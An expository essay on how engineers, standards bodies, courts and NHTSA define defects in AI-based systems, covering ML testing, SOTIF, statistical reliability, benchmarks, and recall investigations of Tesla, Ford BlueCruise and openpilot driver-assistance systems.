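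A defect is a flaw that keeps a piece of work from meeting its requirements or specifications, so that someone needs to repair or replace it. Every fault is a defect, but a defect that a reviewer removes before anyone runs the program never becomes a fault. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 defines these terms similarly, but its definition of an error also includes incorrect system states, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. IEEE has listed its own standard as inactive since March 2020, but testers still use nearly the same definition of a defect, given in imbus' *ISTQB® Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*.

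An engineer who calls something a defect in this sense admits much less than a lawyer would by using the same word. IEEE lets the maker decide whether to remove a defect, and a report counts as closed once the maker plans no further action, even if the defect remains. The maker also chooses the reference standard for what counts as a failure and rates the severity of each failure. An engineer who marks a report "known defect, won't fix" has recorded a departure from a requirement, but a juror may later read those words as an admission of wrongdoing.

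This definition works only if the requirements are right. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) argues that a program fault cannot exist without a specification, so a failure may instead reveal a mistake in the specification. IEEE allows for this, giving the example of requirements that omit a function customers need. Hollander (2025) calls such a mistake a spec bug and suspects that it is the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. His employer, the testing company Foretellix, sells tools for finding these bugs, but the problem is real. For example, if a cruise system is required to ignore stationary objects at high speed, a car that hits a stopped truck at 70 mph has still met its requirements.

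### Is one wrong answer a bug?

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts a function that calculates the next day's date with a model that looks for cancer in medical images. The date function has a specification that defines the right answer for every valid input. If it gets a single date wrong, it has a bug, even if it is right for 99 percent of dates or the developer decides that fixing it isn't worth the money.

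No one can write a similar specification for the cancer model. Developers use machine learning because they can't state the rules for telling a tumor from a shadow. They have a general goal and a collection of labeled images, and they expect some wrong predictions. Kästner therefore argues that a single wrong prediction doesn't justify rejecting a model. He advises engineers to avoid the term "model bug" and to ask whether the model, despite its mistakes, is good enough for a particular use.

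*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, uses the word "bug", which Kästner avoids. It defines a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch "between the existing and the required conditions". The imperfection can be in the data, the program that trains the model, or the software framework underneath. A batch of tumor images that someone labeled as healthy would be a bug, even if the training program ran perfectly.

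The two positions differ less than they seem to. If a hospital requires a model to find 95 percent of tumors and it finds 90 percent, Zhang and colleagues would call that a bug, and Kästner would say that the model is unfit for the hospital's purpose. Neither would object to one missed tumor in a model that finds 96 percent. Both judgments depend on someone having set the required figure, but often nobody has. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) listed missing requirements and missing design specifications among the main problems of learned models in safety-critical systems. Seven years later, *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) still identifies a need for a systematic way to model such requirements.

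Kästner's usage is better suited to a single error, but it can make a serious failing sound like ordinary variation. "Imperfect fit" is too mild a term for a content filter that misses nearly every threat in Tagalog. If the developer had promised that the filter worked in Tagalog, Zhang and colleagues' definition would apply.

### Two standards for the same car

The car industry splits the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which can be random, as when a connector corrodes, or systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. The mistyped braking speed would be a systematic failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from performance limitations, which BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes from these system failures.

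The goal of ISO 21448 is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). These are shortcomings in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs, and they can exist even when every part is working normally. For example, the specification is insufficient if nobody specified what a car should do about a vehicle stopped across its lane. Even with a sound specification, the car's performance is insufficient if its camera can't pick out a dark truck at dusk.

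An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition makes it dangerous. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes triggering conditions as specific conditions in a driving scenario that start a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. Low sun or a wet road that reflects headlights might be one. Engineers also have to consider foreseeable misuse. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* gives the example of a distracted driver who neither sees nor hears a collision warning.

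Engineers then sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in this table are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows moving traffic in daylight | The car approaches a stopped truck at 70 mph and may not detect it |
| Unknown | The car copes with a type of road marking that nobody tested | A reflection that nobody tested makes the car brake hard |

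Testing moves scenarios from the unknown row to the known row. Design changes then make the known hazardous ones safe, or at least safer. A dangerous limitation that the carmaker describes in the manual belongs in the known, hazardous cell, where the standard requires the most specific response.

ISO tells manufacturers to specify during risk evaluation how much residual risk is acceptable. If the risk from the hazard exceeds that level, engineers can improve the sensors or the software, restrict the function to safer conditions, hand control back to the driver in time, or make misuse harder, for example with a camera that watches the driver's eyes. They then test the changed system and evaluate the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. The process leads to a recommendation on release, and after the sale the manufacturer has to monitor the cars and deal with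 new problems as they appear.

The manufacturer therefore accepts the residual risk on everyone's behalf. ASAM summarizes the aim as reducing that risk to a reasonable minimum and showing that further unknown, unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely. Someone at the company has to turn "reasonable" and "sufficiently" into numbers, and the pedestrians who bear part of the risk have no part in that decision. This isn't necessarily improper, since someone has to decide before it's known who will be hurt.

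ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to the AI components of road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for a model, the quality and completeness of its data, protective measures in the surrounding system, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. Under this approach, engineers who find that a training set contains almost no night scenes have a safety problem to resolve even if no test has failed yet.

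UL 4600 is for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it does not cover partial driving automation. Its central requirement is a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A company might claim that its truck stops for stationary vehicles on dry highways, list the ways it could fail to stop, and attach the test results and safeguards for each.

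According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets neither performance criteria nor an acceptable level of risk. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while the development team's own experts assess its technical substance. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the company does not have to show the safety case to the public. The lack of a universal crash limit is defensible, because one would be hard to justify for machines as different as a delivery robot and a 40-ton truck. Letting companies keep the safety case private is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell a strong argument from a weak one approved by an obliging colleague.

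### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, goes further than either car standard. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents arise from flawed requirements and unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Engineers expected its legs to produce a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. Nobody recovered the wreck, but the most likely explanation is that the software, following its requirements, treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

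Making each part more reliable would not have saved the lander. Khlaaf applies the same reasoning to AI. Hardware engineers commonly list the ways each part can fail and estimate how often each failure will happen. She argues that this method misses failures that emerge only from the whole system, and that random failure rates are the wrong measure for software, whose failures come from its design.

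She also separates safety from meeting system requirements. A system requirement might be that an automated car gets into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car that cuts people off to reach its lane can meet the system requirement while violating the safety requirement. In partial automation, one of the interacting parts is a driver who may have stopped watching the road.

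Under this view, almost any accident can look like the result of a flawed requirement, because someone can always write the missing requirement afterwards. An investigator who wants to prevent the next crash can accept that, but a court needs a narrower test, such as whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

ISO 21448 is also difficult to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because it assumes that a product has an intended function and a place to perform it. Khlaaf thinks a general model has so many possible uses that evaluating its risk is intractable. She proposes that developers define an operational design domain for all kinds of AI systems, as carmakers do for driving systems. A developer who did so would have a boundary to test against, but would also have to tell customers that many of their uses are outside it.

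### How a good average can hide a defect

Once engineers give up on judging single answers, they usually set a statistical requirement. Suppose a car's hazard detector must find at least 97 percent of hazards, and in a test with 10,000 of them it finds 98 percent. Only 200 of those hazards occur at night, and the detector finds half of them:

| | Hazards | Found | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
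| Day | 9,800 | 9,700 | 100 | 99% |
| Night | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 98% |

The detector meets the requirement even though it performs no better than chance at night. It would still reach exactly 97 percent if it found nothing at night. The requirement protects night drivers only if it sets a separate figure for night driving.

Kästner recommends measuring accuracy separately for subsets of the test data, which engineers call slices. He suggests choosing them by what matters in use, such as rare cancers or particular groups of patients, and not just by which labels the data has. He warns that results for very small slices are unreliable. In the example, testing on 200 night hazards puts the true detection rate between about 43 and 57 percent, which is precise enough to act on. With only ten night hazards, the range would be too wide to be much use.

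Slicing can also mislead in the other direction. A claimant's expert who tests 100 slices of the data, by weather, color, hour and road type, should expect about five to look unusually bad by chance at the customary 5 percent threshold. A slice that the developer had reason to check before the accident, such as darkness for any camera, is much better evidence than one an expert found afterwards.

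Testers also tend to conclude too much from tests without failures. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, testers need 0.999ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The rule of three approximates the number of trials needed as 3 divided by the failure rate. A company that has run 500 tests without a failure can claim only that the rate is probably below 0.6 percent.

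A single failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another, so 3,000 pictures of the same truck would not count as 3,000 trials. Strictly, the developer has to restart the count after any change to the model. For rare harms, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

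Language models show another gap between average and dependable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

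Much of the drop for the best models is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right about 88.5 percent of the time. The questions were also built from ones that at least one model had already failed, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general. The result still matters to anyone who relies on a model for a chain of steps, because one wrong step can spoil the rest.

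The mistakes in this exam are also harder to document than the hazard detector's night failures. A carmaker can tell drivers that the detector works poorly in the dark, or switch the feature off at sunset. A developer whose model miscounts mugs on one try and counts them correctly on the next can publish the error rate, but cannot tell users when to be careful. Its best option may be to have something else check the answer. The exam results do give some guidance, since visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

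Two models with the same average can have different weak points. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, ranked GPT-6-Astra first outright in 11 of 21 abilities, but behind Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception. Before the researchers added GPT-6-Astra, all eight models had failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in every run. A developer could cite those shared failures as evidence that no better model was available, but could not make that argument about a weakness that a rival had already overcome.

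An average also treats a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose as equal. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave each of 15,000 questions its own cost of error. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. A model that is right with probability p should therefore answer only if

p − (1 − p) × L ≥ −2, which means p ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1)

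If the penalty for an error is 5 points, the model should answer when it is at least 50 percent sure. If the penalty is 50 points, it should be about 94 percent sure. Four of the 20 models tested correctly answered between 60 and 61 percent of the answerable questions, but their overall scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that difference comes from how well they refused questions that had no proper answer. Language models assigned the penalties and people checked only a selection, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the method. A developer that has measured only accuracy does not yet know how serious its model's mistakes are.

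### Engineering definitions and the legal tests

IEEE's definition of a defect is closest to what the law calls a manufacturing defect, because engineers and courts both compare the product with its maker's specification. A claimant who challenges a design is challenging the specification, which is like alleging a spec bug. An engineer and a lawyer can therefore agree on every fact about a crash but disagree about whether the car had a "defect."

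Some engineers do define defects by expectations. O'Reilly's *What Is a Software Defect?* defines a defect from the user's perspective as anything that causes the software not to meet the user's expectations. This is similar to the consumer-expectation test but much broader, since a missing button or a failure to meet one customer's unusual expectations would count. Courts consider only safety, and only what ordinary users expect or, in Europe, what the public is entitled to expect.

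ISO 21448 is closer to the risk-utility test. Both concern unreasonable risk and include foreseeable misuse, and a claimant would propose as alternative designs the same measures that engineers consider for a known hazard. In the night detector example, switching the feature off after dark is what engineers call a functional restriction, and it is also a reasonable alternative design in the legal sense.

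An engineer can stop reducing risk once it falls below the company's criterion, but a court applying section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) asks whether one more improvement was worth its cost. Suppose a carmaker accepts up to 12 severe crashes a year and its fleet has 10. If a $4 million software change would have prevented three of those crashes, each causing $5 million in harm, the system meets the criterion but fails the Hand formula, because the change would have prevented $15 million in harm for $4 million.

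Following a voluntary standard is generally evidence in a maker's favor in US courts, but not a complete defense. It helps most against a negligence claim, less under pure strict liability, and less still if the standard, like UL 4600, sets no acceptable level of risk. IEEE 1044 states that complying with it does not imply compliance with regulations. In a state that uses the consumer-expectation test, a car that swerves off an empty road in good weather may be defective even if its engineers documented their process carefully.

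A system can also have a defect in the engineering sense but not the legal one. Suppose a company requires its detector to find 99.5 percent of hazards but releases it when it finds 99.2 percent. The best rival finds 98 percent, and no known method finds more than 99.2 percent. The detector has a defect under IEEE's definition, but a design claim would probably fail because the claimant could not name a safer alternative. The claimant might argue instead that missing the company's own target is a manufacturing defect, but a court that accepted this would give companies a reason to set lower targets. A company could skip ISO 21448 and still sell a system with no legal defect, since strict liability depends on the product, not on whether the company followed the standard.

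A company that follows ISO 21448 has a record of which hazards it knew about, what it tried and why it accepted the rest, and this record matters again if someone sues. It is probably the company's best evidence if it shows that engineers tested restricting the system at night and found that drivers crashed more without it. But if it shows that a manager accepted a 50 percent detection rate because the average was 98 percent, the claimant's lawyers will want to use it against the company.

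## When does a vehicle regulator treat a known limit as a defect?

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall of cars with a safety defect. It has generally accepted that driver assistance systems cannot detect every hazard. Its recent inquiries focus on whether drivers were still watching the road when the system fell short, and whether the car warned them in time.

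### The Safety Act standard

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires carmakers to notify owners of safety defects and, since 1974, to repair them free of charge. The Act's definition of a defect is circular, since it "includes any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials." Its definition of motor vehicle safety, which is more useful, refers to protecting the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" from a vehicle's design, construction or performance.

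The leading interpretation is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the Wheels case. GM had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. Many owners had put heavy campers on their trucks. GM argued that only failures on trucks loaded within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever their cause, and the trial judge agreed.

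The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle or part has a defect if a significant number fail in normal operation. Normal operation includes the use the maker specified and any "owner abuse" the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary age and wear do not count, and a maker has a defense if it proves that the abuse was unforeseeable. The judges overturned the ruling against GM because the company might still be able to prove that the overloading was unforeseeable.

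GM was relying on a limit that it had documented badly. The plate on each truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, but trucks with these wheels were rated for between 5,500 and 6,700. The manual's table of loaded weights left out the tires that went with the wheels. Even if the limit had been clear, the court's rule would still have counted the failures toward a defect if GM could foresee that owners would exceed it. The judges quoted Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had told a hearing on the Act that carmakers must allow for the fact "that a human being is never going to be perfect."

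The number of failures can be small. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) treats any number that is more than negligible as significant, even if it is a small percentage of the total. In the Wheels case, a government statistician projected that investigators could have documented 1,503 failures among 810,000 wheels, or fewer than two in a thousand. The danger must also be serious enough to concern safety. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a case about steering parts that came after the Wheels case, the majority held that the government should have won on this point without a trial.

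For driver assistance, the equivalent of an overloaded truck is a driver who has stopped watching the road. A carmaker that can foresee this cannot exclude the resulting crashes by pointing to an instruction to pay attention. The analogy is imperfect, because a broken wheel has plainly failed, while a cruise system that does not respond to a parked car may be working as its engineers intended. The Act's reference to design suggests that this can still be a defect, although no appeals court appears to have decided the point.

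One reason is that these disputes rarely reach a court. NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation, may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, and can then ask for a recall. Most carmakers agree to one before the agency orders it. If a carmaker refuses, the government has to prove the defect in court, where the judge owes no deference to the agency's finding. A recall therefore often reflects a negotiation as well as a legal judgment.

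### What the agency said about software

In September 2016, NHTSA (2016) issued Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, which explains how it would apply the Act to automated safety technology. The bulletin gives carmakers notice of the agency's views but is not binding. NHTSA considers software, including updates sent out after sale, to be motor vehicle equipment. It also expects manufacturers to keep looking for safety risks once the cars are on the road and to reduce the ones they find.

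Chemical Facility Security News (2016) quotes the bulletin, in which NHTSA wrote that for software, "when the engineering or root cause of the hazard is known, a defect exists," whether or not anything has failed yet. The hazard must still pose an unreasonable risk, so a gap is not a defect merely because the carmaker understands it. But NHTSA does not have to wait for crashes and count them when the carmaker's own engineers can explain how one will happen.

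NHTSA also warned that a system that shares the driving with a person may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets the driver give up control but does not adequately allow for the driver being distracted when they have to take over again. This applies the Wheels rule on foreseeable abuse to inattentive driving rather than overloading.

### Williston: a limit the agency accepted

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, drove under a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither the driver, Joshua Brown, nor the car had braked, and Brown died.

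NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that carmakers had designed the automatic emergency braking of that time for rear-end collisions, so the industry's systems could not handle a truck crossing the road. It also found that Brown should have had at least seven seconds to see the truck, and that Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. The agency added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

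NHTSA supported its decision by reporting that Teslas had crashed almost 40 percent less often after the company added Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. In 2019 a research firm, Quality Control Systems, obtained the underlying data and found that the mileage records for most of the cars were too incomplete to support the claim.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, was more critical. In September 2017 it attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It also named Tesla's design as a contributing factor. Tesla had told drivers to use Autosteer on highways with entrance and exit ramps, but the car let Brown use it on a road with cross traffic. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode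 and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the car detected his hands moving the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes he used Autopilot.

NHTSA and the NTSB largely agreed about what the sensors could do but drew different conclusions from it. NHTSA counted it in Tesla's favor that systems across the industry could not detect crossing trucks. The NTSB saw the same limit as a reason to keep the system off roads where trucks cross, and it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to build in such restrictions. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. The kind of restriction the NTSB had proposed could have prevented that crash without better sensors.

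### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States (recall 23V-838).

The inquiry began with cars that did not stop for fire trucks, but the recall described a different defect. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The company agreed to the recall without accepting the agency's analysis. Its software update made alerts more visible, added checks when a driver switches on Autosteer away from highways, and introduced a suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for.

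NHTSA published its closing analysis in April 2024. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. For 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. Foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

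The agency concluded that Tesla was an outlier in the industry because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. It found a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and thought the name might contribute to that gap. In 2017 NHTSA had treated the driver's inattention mainly as a reason to clear the system, but by 2024 it treated the same behavior as a consequence of the design. A jury considered a similar combination of a distracted driver and a permissive system in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

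On the day it closed the case, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency's own tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Some of the changes took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse them. This type of defect is harder to fix than a cracked wheel, because another alert removes the danger of inattention only if it makes drivers watch the road.

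### BlueCruise: a gap that engineers chose

Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes a limit that Ford built into the system's adaptive cruise control, which does not respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 mph or more.

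Ford did this to prevent false braking, like the carmaker in the earlier worked example. A faster car needs to detect an obstacle from farther away. If cruise control slows a car gently, by about 7 mph each second, the car needs roughly 420 feet to stop from 62 mph and 615 feet from 75 mph. At such distances, the radar and camera are more likely to mistake something harmless for a stopped car. Ford told the NTSB that how it weighed the risk of false detections was consistent with industry practice.

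Emergency braking is a separate function that can still act above the cutoff, but only when the system detects a real hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with that much confidence at night and at highway speed.

Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph. A driver using it to keep up with traffic on a highway with a 70 mph limit is above the cutoff almost all the time. For that driver, the limit is part of how the cruise control normally works rather than a rare edge case.

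Two crashes early in 2024 led NHTSA to investigate. On February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the center lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, probably at the navigation screen. The car was supposed to alert him after five straight seconds of looking away, but each brief glance at the road reset the timer.

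On March 3, another Mach-E traveling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia struck a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB estimated that the Mach-E's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice the legal limit. She was probably also using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators copied her position in a similar car, the camera system classified a person looking at the phone as looking at the windshield.

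Neither car braked or steered before impact. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before the collision.

In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA25001, which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. The agency lists four crashes in which these cars hit stationary vehicles, including the two fatal ones. Across these cars and other Fords with similar systems, it found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents. Many of the drivers who sent these reports had not expected the cruise control to keep going, and had to brake hard or rely on emergency braking.

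Their surprise is understandable, because Ford's engineers knew about the cutoff but the company had not told drivers. According to the NTSB, Ford states in the owner's manual that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" and warns about detecting vehicles at night without tail lights, but does not say that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed (65 mph according to the NTSB, 62 mph according to NHTSA). The manual also says emergency braking works for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though less well in the dark, which the NTSB found somewhat conflicting.

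The NTSB still mainly blamed the drivers, finding that each had enough time to notice the stopped vehicle and at least begin to avoid it. But it also named the system's inability to respond as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and criticized how Ford had combined its safety features. BlueCruise drivers could switch off emergency braking. They could also set Ford's speed-limit-based cruise control to 20 mph over the limit, or not use it at all, and nothing in the system required a lower speed in a work zone. The board gave Ford credit for restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways, the type of restriction it had wanted after Williston.

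Two of the six new recommendations are for Ford. The NTSB asked the company to improve driver monitoring in new vehicles so that it adds up short glances away from the road and recognizes a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set speed tolerances that account for what the system can do. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, data recording and automatic crash notification, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation. It requested replies within 90 days in its letters of April 14 (NTSB, 2026).

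The NTSB did not recommend that Ford remove the cutoff. It seems to have accepted the sensors' limits and asked for more protection around them. Ford can support the cutoff with the argument about false braking, but that is a better reason for not braking at 75 mph than for offering hands-free driving at that speed. The main benefit of offering hands-free driving appears to be convenience. The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of Nissan and BMW cars, in which partial automation did not lower crash rates more than ordinary crash-avoidance features did.

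Under the Wheels rule, the San Antonio crash is harder for Ford to defend, because a driver who keeps glancing at a navigation screen is an obvious example of foreseeable misuse. In the other crash, Ford could argue that driving drunk at 27 mph over the limit with a phone in hand is the gross abuse that the court excluded. Even that argument might fail. About 30 percent of US traffic deaths occur in crashes that involve a drunk driver, so no carmaker could call drunk driving unforeseeable.

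NHTSA's engineering analysis appears to still be open, and BlueCruise remains on sale. In December, Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford was celebrating that total and had extended hands-free driving to pickups towing trailers. The mileage makes serious crashes look rare, but it is not a defense in itself, because the government only has to show more than a negligible number of failures.

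The same gap has since appeared in openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai that owners can install in many existing cars. NHTSA is investigating the software after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). The Act covers equipment as well as complete cars, so comma.ai is not exempt just because it doesn't make cars.

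### Full Self-Driving: a gap the driver cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also partial automation, despite the name. It relies entirely on cameras, which work less well in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021 and at the same time introduced software meant to detect when the cameras have lost too much visibility.

NHTSA's inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the alleged defect as the software's failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver appropriately. The agency is not alleging that poor camera performance in glare is itself a defect.

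This definition follows from how partial automation works. The driver is the backup for everything the system cannot handle, so a loss of visibility can be tolerable if he knows about it in time to take over. If the car continues as usual when its cameras can no longer make out the road, he has no reason to think anything has changed. He cannot see what the cameras are detecting, and the system may have coped well with similar fog on earlier trips, so he may still need an alert even though, as Tesla could point out, he can see the fog himself.

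The definition also makes the case easier to prove and the fault easier to fix. NHTSA can compare when the cameras lost visibility with when the driver received an alert. It does not have to show that Tesla should have kept the radar, which would mean arguing about the design of millions of cars. If the alert came too late, Tesla might be able to correct it with an update. Handing back control in time is a standard measure for engineers working under ISO 21448.

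The agency began in October 2024 with four crashes and has now identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. In each of the further crashes NHTSA found in similar conditions, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The real number may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data and labeling made it impossible to identify such crashes consistently.

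Tesla started work on an improved version of the detection software on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. When NHTSA published these findings in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

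NHTSA upgraded the inquiry that month to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which focuses on whether the system can detect the loss of visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars and that the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall.

The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter that gave Tesla until August 12 to answer. The questions show what the agency thinks could make this limitation a defect. Several concern the alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any safety studies. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this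 made the system miss more real problems. Ford faced the same trade-off with stationary objects.

Other questions concern what drivers believe the system can do. NHTSA lists fifteen examples of Tesla's publicity and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Elon Musk answered a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." In another, he shared a video of a driver making espresso at the wheel, which will make it difficult for Tesla to call inattention unforeseeable. The agency also asks for any research on how well customers' expectations match the system's abilities, and for every form of misuse Tesla considered when designing it.

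NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us," which it considers relevant to what the company understood about relying on cameras alone. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show what the company concluded. For each relevant update, Tesla must say whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, explain why. A company that fixes a safety defect without a recall has not met its duty to notify owners.

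### How a standard settles the argument

More than two and a half years after the San Antonio crash, NHTSA has not publicly decided whether BlueCruise has a defect. A safety standard makes most of this argument unnecessary. If a new car fails a required test, it does not comply with the law, and the maker must recall it just as it would for a defect. NHTSA does not have to count crashes, decide which misuse was foreseeable or show that the risk was unreasonable, because it made those judgments when it wrote the standard. The maker can ask for an exemption if the failure is inconsequential for safety.

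NHTSA issued such a rule for emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. New cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the brakes must come on automatically, but the rule sets no minimum speed reduction. These requirements also apply in the dark. The compliance date for most vehicles is September 1, 2029, according to the NTSB's March 2026 report.

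The rule also requires cars to pass two tests for false braking, one with a steel plate in the road and one with a gap between parked cars. They may not brake hard in either test, so a carmaker can't comply simply by making the system more sensitive. The industry's main trade association argued that the collision-avoidance requirement was impracticable with available technology. In November 2024, NHTSA rejected a petition to reconsider the rule.

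According to the NTSB's calculations, a car that can just stop in time from 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet away. If the Mach-E in San Antonio had braked equally hard from that distance at 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. The rule sets no minimum speed reduction at 74 mph, so a car could comply and still hit at well above 39 mph.

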